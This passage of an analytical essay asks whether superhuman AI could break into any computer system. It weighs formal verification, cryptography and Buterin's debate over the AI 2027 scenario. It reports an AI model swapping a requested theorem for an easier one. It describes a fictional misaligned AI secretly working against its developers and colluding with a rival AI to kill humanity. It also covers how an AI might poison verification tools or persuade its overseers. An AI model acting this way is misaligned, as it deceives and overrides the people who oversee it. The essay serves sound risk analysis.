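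Optimists can also count one belief twice. Someone who trusts defences to hold only because they doubt that AI will become superhuman can't count the strength of those defences as a second reason for optimism.

### Where a belief came from

A person may also have derived H from S in the sense that believing S led them to believe H. Perhaps they were convinced by an account of superintelligence that included hacking among the AI's powers, and never thought about hacking separately.

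This history doesn't determine what the belief is based on now. The reader might later take a job in security, see skilled testers get into every network they try, and still believe H after losing interest in superintelligence. Someone else might have started with a low opinion of software, then become so impressed by AI that no amount of good software would reassure them.

The history also doesn't determine whether H is true. Nielsen often hears people explain the disagreement about superintelligence by self-interest, saying that the worried want publicity or money for their charities and the sceptics want to get rich from AI. He calls these explanations too glib because many prominent people who worry about the risk have made large financial sacrifices, and the sceptics have far more interest in staying alive than in making money. Even if such explanations were right, they would only explain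 why people hold their beliefs.

A correlation between the two beliefs also wouldn't show that one is derived from the other. Barten, who co-wrote a description of the blitz attack, observes that many of the people most worried about existential risk also expect the most from AI, and that many who are not worried are unimpressed by what it can do. We would expect this pattern if people derived their fears from their view of AI, but also if they met both ideas in the same books and forums, or if evidence of AI's abilities had persuaded them of both.

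### A counterfactual test

A more direct way to find out what someone's belief in H is based on is to ask whether they would still expect AI to be able to break into any system it needed to if S were false and AI stopped at expert level. If not, they derive H from S in the probabilistic sense. If so, something else supports their belief, most likely a view about computer security.

"Expert level" in the question has to cover hacking, since an AI could fall short of people in most fields and still be a superhuman hacker. The question also has to specify the AIs' speed and numbers. Someone could think that ordinary experts would get in anywhere if they were as numerous and as fast as the AIs in Amodei's datacenter. That person's belief in H would not depend on S, but it would still depend on a strong assumption about AI. The person must also still believe H itself. Karnofsky's impression that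 competent people can find many security holes easily passes the test, but it is much weaker than the claim that an AI could break into any system it needed to.

Seth Herd, commenting on the post by Barten and Martin, writes that the defences they and others propose apply to AGI but not really to a superintelligence that can innovate and strategise at a superhuman level. He expects these defences to provide months to years of extra safety. His pessimism about defence seems to depend heavily on AI passing the human level. However, he was discussing defences in general, including those against biological attack, and might answer differently about hacking alone.

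A person can also hold H on two grounds, each of which would be enough. The test would then wrongly make S seem irrelevant, because the person would still believe H without S. To correct for this, we can also ask whether they would still believe H if AI became superhuman but software turned out to be much better defended than expected. Someone who says yes to both questions would have to change their mind about both AI and security before giving up H.

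People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Sabien points out in *Double Crux*, a chapter from a handbook on reasoning, that someone who sees clear evidence against their stated reason may keep the belief anyway, and so discover that they had other, unstated reasons for it. An answer to the counterfactual test is therefore a person's prediction about themselves, which may be wrong.

### Is the offense-defense balance a crux or a proxy?

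Two forum comments give opposite impressions of how much the details of attack and defence matter. One replies to Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), which argues that if AIs able to improve themselves spread to more and more owners, the first owner to attack will probably win. Herd allows that AI might improve network security, but thinks an AI could get around it by hiding, building factories and developing new weapons. The commenter called the offense-defense balance "such a giant crux for me" and said they would act quite differently if they saw plausible arguments that defence would win. They were astonished not to know of any literature on the question, and could offer only an old forum post and a Twitter poll with 30 votes, in which offence was ahead.

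The other comment, by Abram Demski, concerns an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AIs become superintelligent and kill nearly everyone. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, shared the essay on a forum and answered it point by point. Demski summarised Buterin as accepting the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument, but questioning whether the AI could kill nearly everyone with biotechnology, hacking and persuasion. Demski disagreed, arguing that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any specific plan people could devise.

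Gavin Runeblade then wrote that whenever he sees discussions of how a superintelligence might act against humanity, "it seems like a proxy argument" about whether the AI will be that much smarter than people. If he is right, these discussions are like two people arguing over whether a visitor could open a lock when they really disagree about whether the visitor is a locksmith.

The two commenters may both be right about different people. The writer with the giant crux was discussing attack and defence in general, in an exchange that also covered nuclear weapons, and believed that an argument about defence could change their plans. So their belief about attack and defence can't be wholly derived from S. Demski's reply fits Runeblade's description better, since no finding about a particular method of attack would reassure someone who expects the AI to find another.

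Buterin's case is less clear. He granted the superintelligence but doubted that it could use these tools successfully, which suggests that he disagreed about the step from S to H. Nielsen, too, asked his audience to assume that superintelligence had been achieved, and still found much to disagree about. But someone can grant "superintelligence" for the sake of argument and still picture a much weaker AI than their opponent does.

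The same arithmetic shows how this can happen. S covers two cases, one in which AI is slightly better than the best people at nearly everything and one in which it is far better. Suppose Ana and Carl agree that H has a probability of 0.6 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Ana thinks that if AI becomes superhuman at all, there is a 90% chance that it will be far better, so her probability for H given S is about 0.95. Carl puts that chance at 20%, so his is about 0.68. They agree about computer security in both cases, and both assume that AI will be superhuman. They could still argue about hacking, and their argument would be a proxy in the sense Runeblade describes.

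### Looking for a double crux

A method for locating disagreements of this kind comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, and *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) presented it to a wider audience. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for another claim B that they also disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. The person who believes A would give it up if B turned out to be false, and the person who rejects A would accept it if B turned out to be true. Each first looks for their own cruxes, and then they compare lists. Ideally, B is more concrete than A and easier to check. If it isn't, they can look for a further crux beneath it.

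In CFAR's example, two people disagree about whether middle-school students should wear uniforms. Their double crux might be whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Finding the double crux is progress even before anyone knows the answer, because they now agree on what would settle their dispute.

When people disagree about H, the double crux depends on who is arguing. If Ana meets someone who would accept H if they expected superhuman AI, S is the double crux, and they should discuss the future of AI rather than patching. If she meets someone who accepts S but thinks careful owners could make a few important systems impossible to break into, they already agree about S, so they should look for a double crux in the step from S to H. It might be whether such systems can exist, or whether an AI could always find a way around them. Ben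 would believe H with or without S, so he needs to discuss software with almost anyone who disagrees with him.

Sabien describes the method as preliminary and says it has not yet been formally studied. A belief doesn't always have a single crux, and CFAR allows that someone may have eight supporting reasons, any five of which would be enough. One reader of the handbook also complains that people search only among beliefs they already have. The reader recalls people with no medical knowledge discussing whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, who kept looking for a testable belief of their own instead of opening a book on surgery. Two people who know little about computer security could do the same with H, settling on S as their double crux only because AI is the part of the subject they feel able to discuss.

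Barten keeps the questions apart. His list of main cruxes has one entry on whether AI will become capable of taking over and another on whether defence beats offence. In a comment under the post he wrote with Martin, he notes that people have very different ideas of how powerful AI will be at its peak, and suggests that they might agree about the offence-defence balance if they first settled on a particular scenario. Ana and Carl would then agree at once. If Buterin and Kokotajlo assumed the same level of AI ability and still disagreed about whether it could break into a given system, their disagreement would be about security or about who controls the defences, and knowing how much smarter AI will be would not resolve it.

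## The step from superhuman capability to breaking into any system

We can write the step from superhuman AI to the hack-anything claim as an argument with four premises:

1. AI becomes broadly superhuman.
2. Hacking is cognitive work, so a broadly superhuman AI is superhuman at hacking.
3. The systems that matter contain flaws that such an AI could find.
4. The defenders of those systems do not have comparable help.

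If all four premises are true, the AI can break into the systems it needs. Premises 1 and 2 concern capability, and a person could judge them by studying AI progress and the kind of thinking hackers do, without inspecting a server. Premise 3 mainly concerns security, because a flaw has to exist before an attacker can find it. Premise 4 depends on who has which AI and when. That is a large separate question, so this section assumes for now that the premise is true.

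Premise 3 is the hardest to support because the conclusion covers "any" system. If 95 of the 100 systems an AI might want to hack have flaws it could find, it follows only that the AI could hack most of them. The strong conclusion requires such a flaw in every system the AI's plan depends on.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the best-known case that people would lose to a superintelligence. The online supplement to chapter six, "We'd Lose", describes trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as "a dicey affair".

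Yudkowsky and Soares's version of premise 1 doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, they ask the reader to imagine someone who is better than his sister at one thing but worse at two thousand. It would be silly to call the two equal. What matters to them is that AIs are getting better at an ever wider range of skills. Premise 2 then depends on breadth. Once an AI is ahead at thousands of skills, anyone who thinks hacking will be an exception needs a reason.

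*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* also accepts that more intelligence may not always bring more power and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. It denies only that AI will conveniently stop improving close to the human range. This is a good reply to someone who expects AI in general to stall at about our level, since the limits set by physics and computation have no obvious connection with what human brains can do. The reply is weaker for computer security, because people create the limits there. A programmer who manages to write a program with no flaws has deliberately limited what any attacker can do to it, however intelligent the attacker is.

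Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone will secure computer systems widely enough to keep out a superintelligence. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* points out that foreign spies can listen to American officials' calls because the US telephone network is so easy to hack, and that regulators are struggling to fix this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect weak AIs to find and patch many superficial problems, but say that the problems run pretty deep. They think an AI smart enough to overhaul the whole internet until a superintelligence couldn't find a gap would almost surely be dangerous itself.

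Yudkowsky and Soares argue that weak AI can't fix enough security flaws, and that AI able to fix enough of them would itself be a threat. They concede that an internet without gaps is possible in principle. Their argument assumes that no AI could be superhuman at repairing software while staying harmless in other ways, and a narrow system that only writes and proves programs might be a counterexample. They add that locking down the internet and the world's DNA synthesis laboratories wouldn't change their story. They hold a version of the claim that advanced AI can hack anything, but their forecast of catastrophe doesn't depend on it.

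Yudkowsky gave a more detailed reason for pessimism about software several years earlier in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional, about why secure software is so hard to build. One of their examples is the file in which a computer keeps its users' passwords. An ordinary worrier might hide the file in a special part of the disk. Coral dislikes having to assume that nobody can read it, since the code protecting it may have bugs or an attacker may get at the disk by another path. Amber supposes that security experts simply imagine more attacks than other people and block each one, but Coral replies that this is not the key difference. Coral prefers a design that doesn't rely on the file's secrecy, in which the computer checks passwords using only a stored, scrambled version that nobody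 can feasibly unscramble.

This essay partly supports premise 3, because most software depends on many unexamined assumptions, and an AI with a far better imagination than the software's designers would find the false ones. But it also weakens the premise, because Coral's method doesn't require the defender to out-imagine the attacker. Each assumption the designer removes is one fewer that an attacker could exploit.

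### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Critics often ask how a superintelligence would win. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we can know who will win without knowing how. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the book's distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls". Hard calls are predictions about the path, such as the steps a superintelligence would take, where small differences in the world could completely change the answer. Easy calls are predictions about the outcome. For example, an ice cube will melt in a cup of water, though nobody can predict how its molecules will move, and the chess engine Stockfish will beat you, though nobody can say which moves it will play.

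Under Kokotajlo's post, Demski also relied on this inference when replying to Buterin that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any plan people could name. Another commenter, Cody Albert, made the same point when he complained that asking people which method a superintelligence would probably use requires them to think like one, which they clearly can't.

The inference is sound in chess, and we can see why. Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players ever, has a rating of around 2850, while Stockfish has an estimated rating of around 3550. Under the standard formula, the expected score of a player who is 700 points ahead is

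1 / (1 + 10^(−700/400)) ≈ 0.98

or 98 points out of 100 games. The ratings come from a huge number of games, all of which began from the same nearly balanced position. If Stockfish had only a king and its opponent had a king and a queen, a competent club player would win. At noughts and crosses, a careful child could draw with it forever. So to predict the winner without predicting the moves, we need to know that a winning move is available as well as that one side is better at finding such moves.

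Similarly, we can predict that an ice cube will melt in warm water without tracking its molecules, because the laws of physics determine the outcome. No such law governs contests between AIs and civilisations, and there is no record of past ones. Confidence that the AI would win has to come from how much more capable it is and how many ways it has to win.

For a takeover as a whole, the number of ways to win strongly supports Demski's view. If ten independent routes to power each have a 70% chance of working, and the AI can try them all and needs only one, its chance of success is 1 − 0.3^10, or more than 99.999%. Showing that three of the routes are impossible would barely change the forecast, because the other seven would still give the AI a chance of about 99.98%.

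Having many possible targets helps an AI that needs to break into only one of them, but the hack-anything claim is about every system the AI needs. If the AI had to break into ten systems and had an independent 70% chance with each, its chance of getting into all ten would be 0.7^10, or about 3%. Real systems often share software, so the chances wouldn't be independent, but getting into all ten would still be less likely than getting into at least one.

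Using this inference to support a belief about hacking also creates some tension, because if we can't predict the AI's moves, we can't predict that breaking into a certain computer will be one of them. Someone who accepts Demski's view should expect the AI to win somehow, without caring much whether it can hack every system. To conclude that it can, we have to treat each system as a separate game, in which getting in counts as winning and the exploit is the unpredictable move. We then need to know whether each game is winnable, and we can't learn that from the AI's general ability.

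### Is there room to be much better at hacking?

Premise 2 is that hacking is cognitive work, and few people would deny it. But an AI can be far better than people at a cognitive task only if the task leaves room for improvement above the human level, which Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls "headroom". She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that will matter, but she doesn't find this obvious.

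Grace describes several kinds of task that leave little room to improve on human performance. In some, such as tic-tac-toe or solving a Rubik's cube reliably, people already perform about as well as anyone could. In others, people already get most of the possible value. A fork is perhaps 95% as good as a fork can be, so even a brilliant designer couldn't make one twice as good. In a third group, such as forecasting the weather much further ahead, doing better quickly becomes intractable.

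Grace expects a lot of headroom in tasks that are competitive, that benefit from faster thinking, or that people do by very inefficient methods. Looking for flaws in software has all three features. The attacker needs to be better than the defender, a search that takes ten minutes is much more useful than one that takes a year, and a human reader can keep only a tiny part of a large program in mind at once. Premise 2 therefore looks strong by her criteria.

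Yet headroom depends on the target as well as the task. There may be enormous room to get better at finding flaws in general, but no room to get better at finding them in a program that has none. So the headroom objection barely weakens premise 2 and becomes an objection to premise 3.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute a different part of the argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People's brains are much the same as they were thousands of years ago, but better knowledge and tools have given people much more power. They therefore want safety efforts to focus on stopping capable AI systems from gaining power.

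Grace illustrates the same gap by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes mostly from what other people have learned and built. Grace therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to produce better weapons than a whole society can. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician.

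Grace allows an exception for fields where the result depends on the few most capable people. If nobody alive can solve a maths problem of difficulty 10, then the first AI to solve one has surpassed the whole of society, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. Finding a subtle security flaw is closer to solving a hard maths problem than to building a bomb, since one insight can be enough and a thousand mediocre testers may never have it. Hacking also turns capability into power unusually quickly. Someone who discovers a better drug still has to make and test it, whereas someone with a working exploit for a bank's network may control it within minutes.

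Even a superhuman AI has to be able to reach a system before it can use a flaw in it, which is why developers might keep a dangerous AI, or a critical machine, off the internet. It also needs computing hardware, time, and perhaps money or an accomplice. Grace notes that greater intelligence isn't always decisive, since elephants are cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. She knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh every disadvantage in other resources. If its owners watch it closely and let it use only one computer, an AI might know exactly how to break into a system but have no chance to do so.

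Premise 2 therefore supports the claim that a superhuman AI would be extremely good at hacking. The claim that it could get into any system also assumes that the AI has some freedom of action. The four premises don't mention this assumption, and someone could reject it while expecting AI to be as capable as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

### The one-time pad

Noughts and crosses shows that ceilings exist, but cryptography is a more useful example because people rely on it to protect things of value, such as money. A one-time pad is a secret random key, as long as the message, that the sender and receiver share in advance and use only once. To encrypt a message, the sender shifts each letter along the alphabet by the amount given by the matching letter of the key, where A means no shift, B means a shift of one, and so on.

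Suppose an AI intercepts the encrypted message KHM. With the key MDU, it decrypts to YES. With the key XHO, it decrypts to NAY. There are 26^3, or 17,576, possible three-letter keys, all equally likely, and each one gives a different message. The AI therefore learns nothing from KHM about which three-letter message the sender chose. However much it thinks, it can only guess from what it already knew.

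This guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's ability and requires no unproved mathematical assumptions. Most encryption is weaker because it relies on problems that cryptographers think are too hard to solve in practice, and a superintelligence might discover a shortcut that people have missed.

This holds only if the pad is used correctly. The key has to be truly random, and both people have to keep it secret. If the sender uses the same key for two messages, an attacker can subtract one encrypted text from the other, which cancels out the key and leaves the difference between the messages. That is often enough to work out both. The pad also doesn't hide that a message was sent, or stop an attacker who can alter it on the way from changing YES to something else. An attacker can also read the message without any mathematics by copying the key or pointing a camera at the sender's screen.

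So a superintelligence can't break a one-time pad, but it may still be able to read the message in another way, such as by stealing the key or recording what the sender types. Whether it can depends on who guards the key and where the sender is typing.

### What a proof about a program guarantees

Formal verification is meant to create the same kind of ceiling for software. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* (ahelwer.ca, 2018) argues that software can be correct only if its developers write down what it should do and prove logically that it does so.

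Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who disputed the same step from superintelligence to hacking in *AI 2027*, explained machine-checked proof in a May 2026 post, *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?* (Buterin, 2026). His example is the Fibonacci numbers, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Every third number is even. A short argument proves that this continues forever, which checking the first thousand numbers would not. Two odd numbers add up to an even one, and an odd and an even add up to an odd one, so the pattern odd, odd, even repeats. One can write this argument in Lean, a language for proofs, and a simple program then checks every step.

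A computer program is a mathematical object too, so people can try to prove claims about how it behaves. A proof is much stronger than testing because it covers every possible input. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a tester who tried a billion per second would need more than 580 years to try them all. If someone proves that no input can make the program reveal a key, then no attacker can find such an input, however intelligent, just as no attacker could find a new flaw in the 100-flaw program after its defender had found them all.

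Verification also makes the user's job easier because, as Buterin points out, someone who wants to trust the code needs to read only the statements proved about it, not the code itself. One team is writing such proofs for the messaging program Signal. Their theorem is that anyone who eavesdrops while two people set up a conversation and can tell the resulting secret key from a random one could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

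Even this theorem holds only if the eavesdropper just listens and the mathematical problem is in fact hard. A superintelligence might violate either condition, by interfering with the messages or by solving the problem.

### Where verified software has failed

Anyone who relies on premise 3 can point to a long list of flaws in verified software. Buterin, who is enthusiastic about verification, reports many of them. These flaws tend to lie just outside what the proof covered.

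Sometimes the specification is wrong or incomplete. CompCert is a formally verified compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. In 2011 researchers found that it could produce an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a field that can't hold numbers below −32,768. According to Buterin, CompCert's mathematical description of the processor left out this limit, on the assumption that the next tool in the chain would catch such errors. The proof therefore applied to a processor that accepted larger numbers than the real one. An opening lecture at MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, gives a simpler example from outside software verification. Some airlines let passengers change a business-class ticket at any time, and some of their systems correctly applied this flawed rule even after boarding, so a passenger could board, change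 the ticket to the next flight and repeat this indefinitely.

Developers often prove only some of their code correct. The company Cryspen uses formal verification in its cryptographic library, libcrux, but in November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that part of the library produced different keys and signatures on different computers from the same input. Buterin traces this to an unverified fallback routine, for processors that lack a certain hardware feature, which passed the wrong values to an operation. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticised Cryspen for fixing the bug quietly, and asked whether people in formal verification habitually overpromise.

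Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that not all of libcrux is verified yet, that its documentation lists which parts are, and that the code also relies on unverified libraries supplied with the compiler. The company added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. A week after its first post, Symbolic Software (2026) claimed to have found three, two in the mathematical specification of an encryption method and one in a proof that was listed as complete in Cryspen's documentation. The two companies were by then on bad terms, and this is only Symbolic Software's account. If it is right, the limits of the proofs were less clear than even Cryspen believed. That would be a more serious problem than an unverified fallback routine, because owners can put extra guards around code they know is unproved.

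Another verified program, written in Lean, held up well when testers tried to break it using the AI model Claude and AFL, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of inputs. The testers, quoted in jmason.ie (2026), "had a really hard time finding errors", but found two. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which the specification did not rule out. The other was in the C++ runtime, a layer of ordinary software underneath the program that all the proofs assumed to be correct. The author concludes that verification is only as strong as the questions people think to ask and the foundations they trust.

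Hardware is a foundation of this kind. A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it is handling, and someone with the right equipment nearby can work out the key by recording these variations over hundreds of thousands of encryptions. Researchers have tried to prove security against such attackers, but they need a mathematical model of what the attacker can measure. One common model limits the number of points in the circuit that the attacker can observe. Buterin notes that this model misses some leaks, because a signal may reveal how a value has changed as well as what it is now. A superintelligence might think of measurements that no existing model includes.

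A proof can even help the attacker. In 1979 Michael Rabin proposed an encryption scheme and proved that anyone who could recover a message from its encrypted form could also factor a certain huge number, which people believe to be infeasible. Ronald Rivest soon pointed out that the same fact would help an attacker who could trick the recipient into decrypting messages of the attacker's choice. The recipient's answers would let the attacker factor the number and break the scheme. Rabin's theorem was still true, but it didn't cover attackers who could get messages decrypted this way.

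Buterin concludes from these cases that a proof cannot fully establish that software is secure. People who call software secure mean that it does nothing against its users' expectations or interests. Those are in people's heads and nobody can write them down completely, and a proof can only compare one mathematical object with another. He recommends expressing the same intention in several ways, such as a fast program, a slow but readable program and a list of properties, and proving that they agree. Each added version makes it less likely that all of them contain the same mistake.

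### What the failures mean for premise 3

These flaws support the premise for most of today's software. People found them without superhuman help in code written with far more care than usual, and most software has no proofs at all. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities, and *Who watches the watchers*, a post written afterwards on kirancodes.me, says that most running software "was never built to withstand that kind of scrutiny". An attacker who can choose among thousands of targets, as a thief can, would have no shortage of vulnerable ones.

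They don't show that every system has a flaw. A proof rules out whole categories of error, leaving an attacker to search the specification, the unproved code, the hardware and the people. If that leaves little enough to search, careful people may be able to find and fix the flaws there too. Buterin expects software to divide into a "secure core" and insecure edges. Programs at the edges would run with as few permissions as possible, so that breaking into one gains little. Engineers would keep the core small and verify it thoroughly. It might include part of an operating system, or Ethereum itself.

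Whether an attacker can break into such a core depends on how many lines of unproved code remain, what the specification leaves out, whether the attacker can get near the hardware and who holds the passwords. Knowing that the attacker is a superintelligence doesn't settle these details, but it does mean that the defense has to be nearly perfect on each of them, because the AI would probably find any remaining weakness. Steve Omohundro, who wants to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, applies the same approach to the whole system. He thinks the only practical way to get assurance is to model software, cryptography, hardware and even social arrangements formally, and to prove that a specified class of adversaries can't break specified rules. Humans can do this now, but it takes so much work that they usually attempt it only when the stakes are high.

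Someone like Yudkowsky would object to Omohundro's phrase "in a specified class", since the worry about a superintelligence is that it won't stay in the class. A purely mathematical guarantee, such as the one-time pad's, avoids this objection because it holds against all possible attackers. Premise 3 is strongest for electronics and people, because nobody has a list of everything a physical system might leak or everything that might persuade a person.

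### Could a superintelligence defeat the proof itself?

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter under Kokotajlo's post, gives a more radical reply. He was discussing whether people could make a deal with a superintelligence and ask it for tools to check that it would keep its word. He thinks the AI would poison any such tools, even if people demanded mathematical proofs with them. In his view, the proofs would exploit bugs in the software that checks them, or "bugs in human minds" that make people systematically misunderstand what the tools do.

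Buterin acknowledges that Lean itself may have bugs, so a false proof could in principle pass. He also once asked an AI model called Leanstral to prove a statement, and it replaced the statement with an easier one. The resulting proof was useless for his purpose, but Lean could not detect the substitution, because a checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written above it. Buterin advises reading the final statement carefully. However, he calls an example from his own work barely readable, so a person could easily miss a subtle change that an AI had designed to escape notice.

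In Ruthenis's scenario, however, the enemy writes the proof, so it can search for a bug in the checker and construct an argument that triggers it. The AI can't do this if the defenders wrote and checked their proofs before it existed. A checker bug would then help the AI only if the defenders had triggered it by accident and so verified a flawed program. That is possible but much less likely, and defenders can reduce the chance further by running the proof through several independently written checkers. His argument is therefore strongest if people need a superintelligence to verify their systems, which brings back Yudkowsky and Soares's dilemma about AI that is capable enough to be useful. It has little force against a small system that people, or AIs they have good reason to trust, verified earlier.

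The argument that an AI could exploit human judgement is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Somebody has to decide what the specification should say, install updates and hold the authority to make exceptions, and an AI might persuade that person to give it access. Designers can make this harder by requiring several people to approve important actions, or by giving nobody the power to make exceptions, but no known theorem limits what a person can be persuaded to believe.

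If the software, the hardware and the key are sound, the question is again one of capability, because the AI gets in only if it is good enough at persuading people. That depends on how much better than humans anything can be at persuasion. Grace raises the possibility that human behaviour can't be manipulated very far beyond what people have already explored. Someone who finds that plausible could accept that AI will be superhuman at nearly everything, including finding flaws, and still expect a few well-built systems to keep it out. But anyone who expects an AI to be able to persuade anyone of anything will believe that it can get into any system people control, however good the software is.

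## Whether defenders would have superhuman AI too

Premise 4 of the hack-anything argument is that the defenders of the systems an AI attacks do not have comparable help. A bank facing a superhuman hacker is in much less trouble if it has a superhuman security team. Whether it will have one depends on which AIs exist at the time, who controls them and what they are trying to do. People argued about this at length in 2025, after Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario *AI 2027*.

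### What happens in the scenario

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds superintelligence. In its forecasts, 2027 was the most likely year, although the medians were somewhat later.

In the story, OpenBrain's model Agent-2 is a little worse than the best human hackers in February 2027, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once, faster than defenders can respond. Chinese spies steal it in under two hours, using an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the model from each of some 25 servers. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company. These do no serious immediate damage because China has cut DeepCent's main site off from outside networks, so defence does succeed at least once.

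In July, OpenBrain's American rivals release AIs that come close to what it had in January, so they are about six months behind. DeepCent is two months behind. In August, officials in Washington wonder whether a six-month lead in AI would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack.

By September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is so good at hacking that OpenBrain puts it in charge of the company's cybersecurity. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers wanted, and it secretly works against the developers. Researchers find signs of this, but a committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

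Buterin's essay is about the ending that follows from this vote. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4, and OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, and the two AIs agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 America and China replace both with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. It carries out a compromise between the two AIs, though people believe it guarantees peace, and it "has no rival". In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and drones.

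Hacking matters less as the story goes on. By 2028 officials trust Agent-5 and install it in the armed forces, so it has little need to break in. Premise 4 is true here in an extreme way, since the defenders' best AI is the attacker. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, forecasts hacking skill separately rather than simply inferring it from general ability. It also forecasts the chance that an AI would gain full control of the servers it runs on.

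### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly the same, setting aside when superhuman AI will arrive and whether it will be dangerous by default. He thinks this imbalance contradicts the scenario's own forecast that cures for cancer and even ageing will exist by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put disease sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings by then.

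He names three conditions for such defences to work. Physical security must be run by local authorities who are not all puppets of Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every other country's defences and switch them off at once. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. He says pessimists often treat the last two conditions as hopeless. Pessimism about the second is close to the claim that advanced AI can hack anything, applied to the systems that keep people alive.

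Buterin concedes that if only an attacker had a superintelligent bug-finder, they would find many software bugs in the short term. But if such tools were widely available, he expects developers to run them in their automatic checks on new code and find all the bugs before release. In his view, the "endgame" would then strongly favour defence. This is the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where defenders have searched so thoroughly that attackers find nothing they missed.

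He has little direct evidence for this. He extrapolates from a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code written with the best security techniques. The data come from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. He also points to progress in sandboxing, which means confining a program so that a flaw in it cannot harm the rest of the computer. He acknowledges that very smart people in cybersecurity are mostly less optimistic than he is.

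Buterin still expects some bugs to survive, because companies will prefer more features to fewer flaws in unimportant software, and because it is hard to state exactly what people want any software to do. He thinks neither problem affects whether an attacker can take control of "the thing keeping us alive". He seems right about unimportant software, but the difficulty of stating what people want is harder to dismiss, as the flaws in formally verified programs showed.

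### From superintelligence to secure software

Buterin then offers an argument for readers who reject his view of today's software. The scenario describes a superintelligence that he summarizes as 100 million copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed, which would do more than 650 million years of thinking in a day. If all that work couldn't produce critical code without exploitable flaws, he says, we should doubt that superintelligence is anywhere near as powerful as the scenario assumes.

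Buterin reverses the pessimist's argument that superhuman AI would leave no software safe. He supposes that nobody can make software safe and concludes that AI is not so superhuman. If superhuman AI implies that secure code is possible, then proof that secure code is impossible would count against superhuman AI.

Suppose Ana gives superhuman AI a probability of 0.9. She thinks there is a 0.9 chance that someone can secure critical software if AI becomes superhuman, and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. If she learned that nobody could ever secure such software, her probability of superhuman AI should fall to about 0.56.

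The argument works because a superintelligence could presumably both find any flaw that exists and write a program that has none. An attacker with the first ability would lose to a defender who had already used the second. So the assumption of superhuman AI can lead to the conclusion that everything is hackable or that critical systems are safe, depending on whom the AI works for. Buterin's optimism here is derived from the same assumption as the pessimism it answers, and it doesn't depend on figures about bugs.

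The argument still needs one assumption about computer security, that secure code is possible in principle. If secure systems are impossible for a reason unrelated to intelligence, such as chips that always leak a little information, then the failure of 100 million superintelligent copies to build one would be little evidence about how intelligent they are. Similarly, an AI could be superintelligent and still be unable to break a one-time pad.

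Even if the copies could write secure code for defenders, they might not do it. In the ending Buterin discusses, all 100 million of these superintelligent programmers work for the other side, so defenders would get no secure code from them. Most of the replies to him are about this problem.

### Takeoff speed

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander explains why AI in the scenario gets so far ahead of the rest of the world. He expects AIs to speed up AI research mainly by using existing chips more efficiently, which doesn't require new factories or new laws. The project estimated that this would take AI to superintelligence in about a year, leaving a data centre full of superintelligences "in a world which is otherwise unchanged". He contrasts this with a slow takeoff, in which AIs that are 30% smarter would be acting on a world already improved by AIs that are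 25% smarter.

Buterin's complaint therefore fails if takeoff is fast. The writers give one side superhuman powers before the other because they think a one-year takeoff would do that. They could be wrong, but their mistake would be about AI research. For instance, a shortage of chips for experiments might slow it more than they expect.

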